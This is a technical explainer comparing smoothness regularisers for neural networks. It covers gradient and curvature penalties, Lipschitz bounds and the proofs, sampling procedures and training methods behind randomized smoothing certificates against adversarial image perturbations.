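# Smoothness regularisers for neural networks: randomized smoothing, gradient penalties and curvature regularisation compared

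## What does it mean for a neural network to be smooth?

A neural network is smooth when a small change in its input or weights produces only a small change in its output. Ordinary training adjusts the weights until the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, is low on the training examples, but it does not constrain the outputs for inputs a short distance away. Smoothness regularisers are training or prediction methods that try to make the network smooth there too. Three families of these methods have long been used. One averages over random noise, one penalises the size of a gradient, and one penalises curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes.

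In mathematics, a smooth function is one with enough continuous derivatives, but such a function can still change very steeply. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber et al., 2020) calls neural network smoothness "a broad, vague, catch all term". It argues that a useful definition leaves open how to measure distance and how local or global the requirement should be.

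### The loss around one image

The standard example comes from image classification. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) reproduces a well-known picture of a panda to which researchers had added noise too faint to see. The noise changed the network's label to "gibbon".

To see how this can happen, write the image as a list of pixel values x, hold the weights and the correct label fixed, and let ℓ(x) be the loss at that image. Now add a small change v. A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and its bend there, gives

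$$\ell(x+v) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top v + \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top H v .$$

The vector g is the input gradient, which holds one derivative per pixel. The term gᵀv multiplies each pixel's change by its derivative and adds up the results. If the loss were linear in the input, this term would equal the change in the loss exactly.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and ½vᵀHv is the correction for curvature. The eigenvalues of H measure the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. If v has length 1 and points along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the correction is λ/2. A large positive λ means the slope increases quickly in that direction.

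One dimension is enough to show how the two terms interact. Suppose the input is a single number, the loss there is 0.2, and the answer flips once the loss reaches 0.7. (For a two-class classifier with the usual log loss, the true threshold is log 2, or about 0.69.) Solving the expansion for v gives the distance to the flip:

| Gradient g | Curvature H | Change v that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|
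| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.00 |

With the gradient held at 1, more curvature brings the flip closer. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with curves that have the same loss and slope at one point but bend away at different rates. The bottom two rows show the effect of cutting the gradient tenfold. If the loss is a straight line, the safe distance grows tenfold to 5.00, but at a curvature of 20 the flip only moves from 0.18 to 0.22. The 5.00 is unreliable for a real network because it assumes that the loss stays straight for five units. A small gradient at the image itself is therefore weak evidence of safety.

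There is a wrinkle in the notion of curvature. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is piecewise linear in its input, so the second derivatives of its raw outputs are exactly zero almost everywhere, however sharp the kinks nearby. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore compare gradients at two points a finite distance h apart:

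$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}.$$

In practice, then, "curvature" usually means how much the gradient changes over a distance that the researcher has picked.

The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives of the network's outputs, rather than its loss, with respect to the inputs (Flake and Pearlmutter, *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*). A ten-class classifier has a Jacobian with ten rows, one per class score. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of those rows, and with the usual loss the coefficients shrink as the network becomes confident and correct. So the loss gradient can be tiny at an image where the Jacobian is large.

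Gradient, Jacobian and Hessian all describe one point. The Lipschitz constant covers a whole region. It is the smallest K for which

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le K\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

holds for every pair of points in the region. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes it as the worst-case sensitivity of the outputs to small input changes. The constant can refer to the loss as well, and then it gives a simple guarantee. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, show that if the loss has Lipschitz constant L and the answer flips at loss ℓ₀, any change that flips it has size at least (ℓ₀ − ℓ(x))/L. In the example above, with L = 2, that is 0.25.

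A good value of L is hard to find for a deep network. The easy upper bound is the product of the layers' constants, so ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if the network's output never changes that fast near any real image.

A network can also be too smooth. Rosca and colleagues point out that a constant function is perfectly smooth but useless, and they cite evidence that a classifier's accuracy drops significantly once its Lipschitz constant becomes too low. They add that it matters where the smoothness constraint applies. Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so constraining the entire input space uses network capacity on regions that contain no data.

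### Attacks, budgets and accuracy

The panda picture with its added noise is an adversarial example. Anderson and colleagues define one as an input x′ that lies within a distance ε of the original x and that the network classifies differently. The size of this perturbation budget, ε, is meaningful only with a stated norm, the way of measuring distance. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel a little. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels, the full range, in one pixel, or 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels.

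The gradient g is best measured in the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The dual norm of g is the largest value of gᵀv over all v of size at most 1, so the most that the first-order term can add within a budget of ε is ε times the dual norm of g. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, because an attacker who can move every pixel by up to ε will move each one in whichever direction raises the loss.

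In high dimensions, many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the loss. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and every entry of the loss gradient has size 0.01. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (about 8 levels out of 255) can then raise the loss by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or about 0.92, even though each coordinate contributes at most 0.0003.

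Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a given attack. The two can differ greatly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and measured 94.9% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8 levels.

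Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change within the budget alters the answer. Robust accuracy shows only that a particular attack failed, and a better attack may still succeed. The certified radius is the distance around an input that the proof covers. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

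The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises the loss and moves the result back within the budget if it exceeds it. The simpler fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size ε in every pixel. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4 levels, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found 38.0% accuracy under the single step and 0.2% under twenty steps of PGD. They attributed the gap to curvature, since the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss nearby when the surface bends.

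Adversarial training defends a network by training it on attacked images. Each training step uses an attack, usually PGD, to search for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Adversarial training is the usual benchmark for smoothness penalties, which are meant to have a similar effect without the search.

A network can also look robust without being so. In gradient masking, the network's gradients make gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples remain close by. Finlay and Oberman describe a defence that shrinks the gradients by flattening the output probabilities, which also shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers. In the one-dimensional example, the prediction flips at the same distance with a gradient of 0.1 and a gap of 0.05 as with a gradient of 1 and a gap of 0.5. AutoAttack, a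 fixed set of attacks that researchers use as a common test, includes an attack that needs no gradients, partly to catch such cases.

### Early history

Penalties on input derivatives predate the literature on adversarial examples, which took off around 2013. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, introduced double backpropagation, which adds to the training loss a term that depends on the Jacobian. They wanted small changes in the image of a character to leave the output unchanged, so that the network would do better on characters it had not seen. Flake and Pearlmutter give the added term as the squared norm of the input gradient. The method is called double backpropagation because one backward pass finds the gradient with respect to the input, and another finds how the penalty on that gradient depends on the weights. Bishop (1995),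 in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered a technique that was already in use and takes less computation, adding random noise to the inputs during training. He showed that for small noise it amounts to a penalty on the squared derivatives of the outputs.

### Three methods in two places

So far we have varied the input with the weights fixed, but we can also vary the weights with the data fixed. The Taylor expansion keeps the same form, except that g and H now contain derivatives with respect to the weights. Each of the three methods has a counterpart in this setting.

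| | On the inputs | On the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Average over noise** | Whether the most frequent answer around an image survives a shift of the image | The average loss over random nearby settings of the weights |
| **Penalise the gradient** | How fast the loss starts to rise when the image changes | How fast the loss starts to change when the weights move |
| **Penalise curvature** | How quickly that slope steepens within the budget | How quickly the weight gradient changes, usually along its own direction |

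The case for the right-hand column is that somebody may later alter the weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, study language models that have gone through unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove particular knowledge. An attacker who can fine-tune such a model on a few examples may bring the knowledge back, and the fine-tuning is a perturbation of the weights in the same way that faint noise is a perturbation of an image. Their main tool is sharpness-aware minimization, which trains against the worst nearby setting of the weights, but they also write down all three methods in the column. With θ for the weights, the modified losses are:

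- noise: $\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[\ell(\theta+\delta)]$, where δ is Gaussian;
- gradient: $\ell(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta)\|_2$;
- curvature: $\ell(\theta) + \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta+\mu u) - \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta)\|_2$, where u is the unit vector along the gradient.

The constants ρ and γ set the strength of the penalties, and μ is the distance over which the gradient may change. Taking the derivatives with respect to x instead of θ makes the two penalties closely resemble those that Finlay and Oberman, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, apply to images, though details such as squaring and the choice of norm differ. The noise row does not translate as directly from θ to x.

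### Two meanings of "randomized smoothing"

The same name covers two procedures, and only one of them proves anything about attacks.

In work on adversarial examples, randomized smoothing is a prediction method. Cohen and colleagues build a smoothed classifier from any ordinary network, called the base classifier. For an image x, the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier outputs most often when Gaussian noise is added to x. At test time, the base classifier votes on many noisy copies of each image, and the vote shares are used to compute a certified ℓ2 radius. Adding noise to the inputs during training helps the base classifier classify these copies correctly, but does not itself provide the certificate.

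In optimisation, randomized smoothing changes the objective. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (Duchi, Bartlett and Wainwright, 2012) replaces a function f(x) with its average E[f(x+Z)] over random Z. Here x is the quantity being optimised, so it corresponds to a network's weights rather than to an input image. For instance, the function |x| has a corner at zero, where it has no derivative. Averaging it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives a rounded curve that has a derivative everywhere and a minimum of about 0.8σ. Fast gradient methods need this kind of smoothness. The paper's theorems concern how quickly the optimisation converges and cover only convex problems, which excludes training a deep network.

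The weight-noise loss of Fan and colleagues is based on this second meaning. Training averages the loss over random shifts of the weights, but prediction uses one ordinary network, without a vote. This training may make the network more resistant to tampering, but that has to be tested by experiment. The network has no certified radius in input space or weight space.

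## How does randomized smoothing turn noise into a guarantee?

As a defence against attacks, randomized smoothing lets a base classifier vote on noisy copies of an image. If f(x) is the class that the base classifier returns for an input x, the smoothed classifier g (the letter no longer stands for a gradient) is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

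The noise η adds an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The user picks one σ for all images.

The noisy copies form a cloud of points centred on x. If an attacker moves x a short distance, the cloud moves with it, and the old and new clouds overlap almost completely. The network then classifies nearly the same mix of inputs as before, so the vote shares can change only a little, however erratic its predictions are at individual points.

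The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph has 150,528 coordinates, so at σ = 0.5 the noise typically has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one.

### The theorem

Suppose f returns class A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and returns the runner-up, class B, on a share p_B. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g returns A at every point x + v with ‖v‖₂ < R, where

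$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The runner-up's share can't exceed 1 − p_A. Substituting that value for p_B gives the simpler formula R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is positive whenever A wins more than half the votes. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) gives both versions and notes that the radius is larger if the runner-up's share is known. The difference matters most when the losing votes are spread across many classes. If p_A is 0.6 and no other class gets more than 0.1, then at σ = 0.5 the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the simpler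 one gives 0.13.

The theorem assumes nothing about the network f, which can have any architecture and any training, and can even be random. The radius depends on the network only through the two probabilities, so the method works on networks too large for other kinds of proof. A network that handles noise badly will have a low p_A and a small radius, or none.

### The proof

With two classes and a fixed change v, we know that f returns A with probability p_A when the noise is centred on x. We want to show that f still returns A more than half the time when the noise is centred on x + v. Since we know nothing else about f, we must find the base classifier consistent with p_A that returns A least often around x + v, and check that it still does so more than half the time.

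The region where a base classifier returns A must contain a share p_A of the noise around x. The worst such region contains as little as possible of the noise around x + v. We can build it by adding points z in increasing order of the ratio of the noise density around x + v to the density around x, until the region holds a share p_A of the noise around x.

No other region with the same share of the old noise has a smaller share of the new noise. Any other such region must include some points with a higher ratio and leave out some with a lower one. Swapping the first for the second in equal amounts, measured by the old noise, reduces the region's share of the new noise. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell which of two distributions a sample came from. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) presents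 the same step as a fractional knapsack problem, in which you fill a bag of fixed capacity by taking the items with the best ratio first and splitting the last one if it doesn't fit.

**Its shape.** For Gaussian noise the ratio of the two densities is

$$\frac{\text{density around } x+v}{\text{density around } x} = \exp\!\left(\frac{v^\top (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|v\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

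The ratio depends on z only through vᵀ(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of v. All points at the same distance along v have the same ratio, so the worst region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v.

Along the single direction v, the noise is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, which is why the very large total length of the noise vector does not appear in the radius. For the half-space to contain a share p_A of the noise around x, its boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, which is 1.16 in the example.

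**The shift.** Moving the centre from x to x + v brings it closer to the boundary by exactly ‖v‖₂. The probability of A under the worst classifier is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|v\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as ‖v‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the two-class radius. With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the vote for A can fall as follows:

| Size of the change ‖v‖₂ | Lowest possible vote for A |
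|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 1.16 | 0.50 |
| 1.50 | 0.25 |

With more than two classes, we also need an upper bound on the vote for the runner-up, B. That vote rises most, to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖v‖₂/σ), when B's region is a half-space in the direction of the shift. Class A stays ahead while its lowest possible vote exceeds B's highest. Solving that inequality for ‖v‖₂ gives the full formula, which has a factor of one half because the two votes move towards each other.

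### In what sense the radius is tight

Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about f. For any change v longer than R, we can use the half-spaces from the proof to build a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version gives a different answer at x + v. So if we know only the two probabilities, the set of changes we can certify is exactly an ℓ2 ball.

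An attack need not exist just outside the radius for the network being certified. One does exist for a two-class linear classifier, because its boundary is flat. Smoothing leaves this classifier unchanged, and R equals the true distance to the boundary for any σ.

At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier for which the formula gives a very small radius although the true radius is infinite. Let the input be a single number, with σ = 1, and let f return B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At x = 0 the noisy vote is 54% for A, so the certified radius is only 0.1. But because 0 is the centre of the B interval, moving x in either direction reduces the vote for B, so the smoothed classifier returns A everywhere. The proof cannot certify a larger radius because the same 54% could have come from a classifier that returns A on a half-space whose boundary is 0.1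 away.

More information about f would rule out some of these bad cases. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) proposes querying the base classifier under several noise distributions to compute the certificate, while still using only one for the smoothed prediction. A generalised form of the Neyman–Pearson lemma then combines the results. The extra queries leave the classifier unchanged and only bring the provable radius closer to the true one.

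### The guarantee as a Lipschitz bound

A second derivation of the theorem shows more clearly why it belongs with other smoothness methods. Let p(x) be the probability that f returns a given class on noisy copies of x. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, prove that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ in the ℓ2 norm, so moving the input by v changes Φ⁻¹(p(x)) by at most ‖v‖₂/σ. This holds for any f, even one that jumps between classes at every step.

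A change v to the input can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖v‖₂/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2‖v‖₂/σ, so the prediction stays the same whenever ‖v‖₂ is less than the radius (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This guarantee has the same form as Finlay and Oberman's, a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. With smoothing, the noise determines the constant, so we know it without examining the network's internals.

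Why measure the vote on the Φ⁻¹ scale instead of using p directly? Salman and colleagues first show that p itself has Lipschitz constant at most √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8/σ. A radius based on this alone can never exceed 0.63σ, even if every noisy copy gets the same label. In the running example it gives 0.31 where the theorem gives 1.16. (Their stronger result implies that 0.4/σ would do, which doubles these figures but leaves a ceiling.)

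A single constant is too pessimistic for lopsided votes because it has to allow for the steepest possible slope, which occurs when the vote is evenly split. When p is 0.99, it can at first fall at most about a fifteenth as fast, because only a thin tail of the noise lies across the boundary. The Φ⁻¹ scale accounts for this, and the radius it gives grows without limit as p approaches 1.

To prove the 1/σ bound, Salman and colleagues find the f that, among all those with a given vote p, makes p change fastest in a given direction. It is again a half-space, by the same kind of swap as in the first proof. The first proof handles a shift of any size directly, whereas the Lipschitz proof bounds the slope at each point and then adds up the changes along the path. Both proofs give the same radius because, for a half-space, Φ⁻¹(p) is a straight line with slope 1/σ.

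### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so we estimate it from a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues give one algorithm for prediction and another for certification. Both have a failure probability α that the user sets in advance, and both can abstain.

The prediction algorithm classifies n noisy copies of the image and takes the two classes with the most votes. It then tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split that uneven. It returns the leading class if the p-value is at most α and abstains otherwise. With 100 votes and α = 0.001, it returns a class for a split of 70 to 30 but abstains at 60 to 40. The probability of returning a class other than g(x) is at most α. For a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that the algorithm abstained on 12% of images with 100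 votes, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Certification needs a radius as well as a class, and it works as follows:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues use 100) and take the most frequent class as a guess for A.
2. Classify a large number n of fresh noisy copies (they use 100,000) and count the votes k for that class.
3. From k and n, compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with probability at least 1 − α.
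4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The two batches are separate because the class that leads in a small sample probably does so partly by chance, and reusing the same votes would overstate its share. If the first batch picks the wrong class, that class will usually get less than half the votes in the second, and the algorithm will abstain. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the votes that do not go to A go to a single runner-up, so the simple formula for the radius understates it only slightly.

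Step 3 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact method from 1934. The bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing k or more votes out of n is exactly α. For any smaller p, that chance is below α. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies vote for A and α = 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.989. At σ = 0.5 this gives a radius just under 1.15, close to the 1.16 we would get if p were known to be 0.99. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the share is the same, but the lower bound drops to about 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

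Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p_A is 1. If the true probability is p, the chance that all n copies vote for A is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/n), so the largest radius that n votes can ever certify is σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At α = 0.001 this works out as:

| Votes, all for one class | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius | At σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
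| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues say that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 10⁵ samples; the formula gives about 220,000, which is the same order of magnitude. The ceiling on the radius shows in their ImageNet results, where the classifier with σ = 0.5 has 29% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 and 0% at 2.0.

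Requiring more confidence, however, lowers the ceiling on the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 votes, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers it from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The practical burden is the number of votes. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) still gives tens of thousands of network evaluations per input as typical for the standard method.

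The other way to raise the ceiling is to increase σ. But more noise makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p_A, so how far σ can usefully be increased depends on how accurately the base classifier labels noisy images.

### What a certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the base network f. It remains valid even if an attacker can change f's answer at x with a tiny perturbation. Anyone who certifies g but deploys f alone, to avoid the extra computation of voting, has no guarantee.

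The prediction algorithm, which estimates g, can abstain even within the certified radius, because the theorem guarantees only that A remains the most probable class there, possibly by a small margin. In the running example, a change of size 1.1 can reduce the vote for A from 99% to 55%. With 100 noisy copies, the algorithm will then nearly always abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this to force abstentions, and they suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A leads by some margin.

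The failure probability α limits the chance that the random noise drawn during certification produces a false certificate, not the chance that an attack succeeds. With α = 0.001, the chance of a false certificate is at most 0.1% for each image, so we should expect at most ten in a test set of 10,000 images. Cohen and colleagues computed a lower bound on certified accuracy that allows for such errors, and found the difference negligible on 500 ImageNet images.

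A certified answer can still be wrong, because the certificate only rules out a change of answer nearby. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) runs the certification algorithm on adversarial examples that fool a smoothed classifier. The resulting radius is the distance within which the classifier keeps giving the wrong answer, and the paper uses it to measure the strength of the attack.

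Finally, each certificate covers a single input, so the standard method needs a new vote for each new image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls classical certification pointwise for this reason, and proposes computing certificates for fewer inputs in exchange for a weaker guarantee that holds on average over inputs.

### Earlier proofs and other norms

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) used the method before Cohen and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. In their system, PixelDP, they added noise to a network, averaged its class scores and proved a certified radius on datasets including ImageNet.

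Their proof borrows from differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a database without exposing any individual record. A differentially private algorithm adds enough noise that changing one record can alter the probability of any output only slightly. Lecuyer and colleagues treat the image as the database and its pixels as the records. If a change within the budget can raise or lower the probability of a class by at most a factor e^β plus a small constant γ, then the top class is safe whenever

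$$p_A > e^{2\beta}\, p_B + (1+e^{\beta})\,\gamma .$$

The noise can be added after an early layer of the network instead of to the image itself, provided that training limits how much the layers before the noise can amplify a change in the input.

This argument is correct, but for Gaussian noise it certifies a smaller radius than it could, because the privacy inequality only approximates how two Gaussians overlap. For p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the formula as rewritten by Cohen and colleagues gives a radius of about 0.28, roughly a quarter of the provable 1.16. An intermediate proof by Li, Chen, Wang and Carin (2018) bounds the overlap with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Passing two noise distributions through the same classifier cannot increase the divergence between them. According to Cohen and colleagues, the exact radius is only moderately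 larger than the one from this proof.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) returns to the link with privacy, restating the Neyman–Pearson argument in terms of f-differential privacy, a newer and more precise version of the theory. It applies the result to noise added during both training and prediction, to defend against attackers who tamper with the training data.

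Gaussian noise leads to the ℓ2 norm because the ratio of the two densities depends on v only through its length and direction. Other noise gives other norms. Laplace noise has a density proportional to exp(−|u|/b) in each coordinate, where b sets its spread. When the centre moves by v, the ratio of the new density to the old one is at most exp(‖v‖₁/b) at every point, so no class probability can change by more than that factor. Class A therefore stays ahead as long as

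$$\|v\|_1 < \frac{b}{2}\,\log\frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

This is the condition of Lecuyer and colleagues with γ = 0, and it certifies changes measured in the ℓ1 norm.

A Gaussian certificate also implies a weak certificate for the ℓ∞ norm. If every coordinate may change by up to ε, the ℓ2 length of the change can reach ε√d, where d is the number of coordinates. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 therefore covers changes of up to about 0.021 per coordinate, or 5 levels out of 255. For a photograph with 150,528 coordinates, the same radius covers less than one level.

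*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* credits Yang and colleagues (2020) with a general recipe for matching noise distributions to norms. The underlying lemma works for any pair of distributions. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) applies it by collecting the points where the shifted density is at most κ times the original one, with κ chosen so that these points hold a share p_A of the original noise, and then computing their share of the shifted noise. With Gaussian noise, the points form a half-space and their share of the shifted noise has a short formula. Other noise can produce a more complicated region, or a set of separate points if the inputs are discrete. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* extends the method to inputs with both continuous and discrete parts, where an attacker may change both at once.

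## What does randomized smoothing gain and cost in practice?

The certificate holds for any base classifier, but it is of little use unless that classifier can recognise images through heavy noise, which ordinary networks can't do. Lin and colleagues ran the standard procedure at σ = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. Even at a radius of zero, the procedure certified the right answer for only 8.4% of images, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. With noise in training, the figure was 63.4%. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.4% without noise in training and 56.5% with it.

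### Training the base classifier

Let F_y(x) be the probability that the base network gives to the correct class y. Cohen and colleagues train with Gaussian augmentation, which minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[-\log F_y(x+\eta)\big].$$

Each training step adds fresh noise to every image and updates the network to reduce the usual log loss on the noisy images. The noise normally has the same σ as at test time, and the method takes hardly more computation than ordinary training.

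This objective differs slightly from the one that would best suit the smoothed classifier. Suppose the correct class gets probability 0.98 on half the noisy copies and 0.10 on the other half. The average probability is 0.54, which gives a loss of 0.62, but the average of the separate losses is 1.16, nearly all of it from the bad copies. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss is never smaller than the loss of the average probability, so lowering it helps. But much of the training then goes toward improving predictions on copies that the correct class could win the vote without.

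Salman and colleagues, whose Lipschitz proof appears in the previous section, apply adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. For each training image they look for the nearby point that hurts the average most:

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[F_y(x'+\eta)\big].$$

PGD can carry out this search by approximating the expectation with an average over a few noise samples. Training then lowers the loss on noisy copies of x′. Attacking the base network alone would be less useful, since it would find points that are misclassified in a single evaluation but don't change the vote. The drawback is the extra computation, because each PGD step runs the network on several noisy copies.

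Zhai and colleagues (2020) do without the attack. Their method, MACER, puts the certified radius itself into the loss. It adds to the classification loss, for each image that the smoothed classifier already gets right, the term

$$\lambda\,\frac{\sigma}{2}\,\max\Big\{0,\;\gamma-\big(\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(\hat p_B)\big)\Big\}.$$

Apart from the cap γ, this is the radius formula with its sign reversed, so lowering the loss raises the radius. The cap stops training from enlarging a radius that is already large. Vote counts have no useful derivative, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no votes. MACER therefore uses average class probabilities for p̂_A and p̂_B.

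Jeong and Shin (2020) ask the network to give the same answer on every noisy copy. With F̄(x) for the average prediction over the noise, their consistency method adds two terms to the augmentation loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\eta)\big)\big] + \mu\,H\big(\bar F(x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the prediction on one copy is from the average prediction. A network could make this term zero by giving every class the same probability on every input, so the second term penalises the entropy H, which is largest when all classes are equally probable.

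Training with noise can also include weight regularisation. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study a classifier that takes a majority vote over predictions made with noise in both its inputs and its weights. Their bounds on its error and certified radius depend partly on each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. They lower that norm by penalising correlations between a layer's outputs under noise, which takes little extra time.

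### Removing the noise before classification

Salman et al. (2020) proposed denoised smoothing, which avoids retraining the classifier. It passes each noisy copy through a denoiser D and gives the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier f. The certificate still holds because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so D followed by f can serve as the base classifier.

Carlini and colleagues (2022) replaced the purpose-built denoiser with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise. At step t of its noising process, a diffusion model works with images of the form

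$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon ,$$

where ε here is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as t increases. Dividing by √ᾱ_t gives x plus noise with standard deviation √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t). The method picks the t at which this equals σ, rescales the noisy copy and asks the model for its estimate of the clean image in a single step. Image generators normally take many small steps, but that would be slow here and would let errors build up.

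Both models can come straight off the shelf. However, the denoised image is not quite the original. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write out the difference. If the model's estimate of the noise is ε̃, the denoised image is

$$\hat x = x + \sigma\,(\epsilon - \tilde\epsilon),$$

so any mistake in the estimate reaches the classifier multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the gap between the original and the denoised image widened steadily as σ grew. This is a covariate shift, meaning that the classifier receives inputs from a different distribution than the one it learned from.

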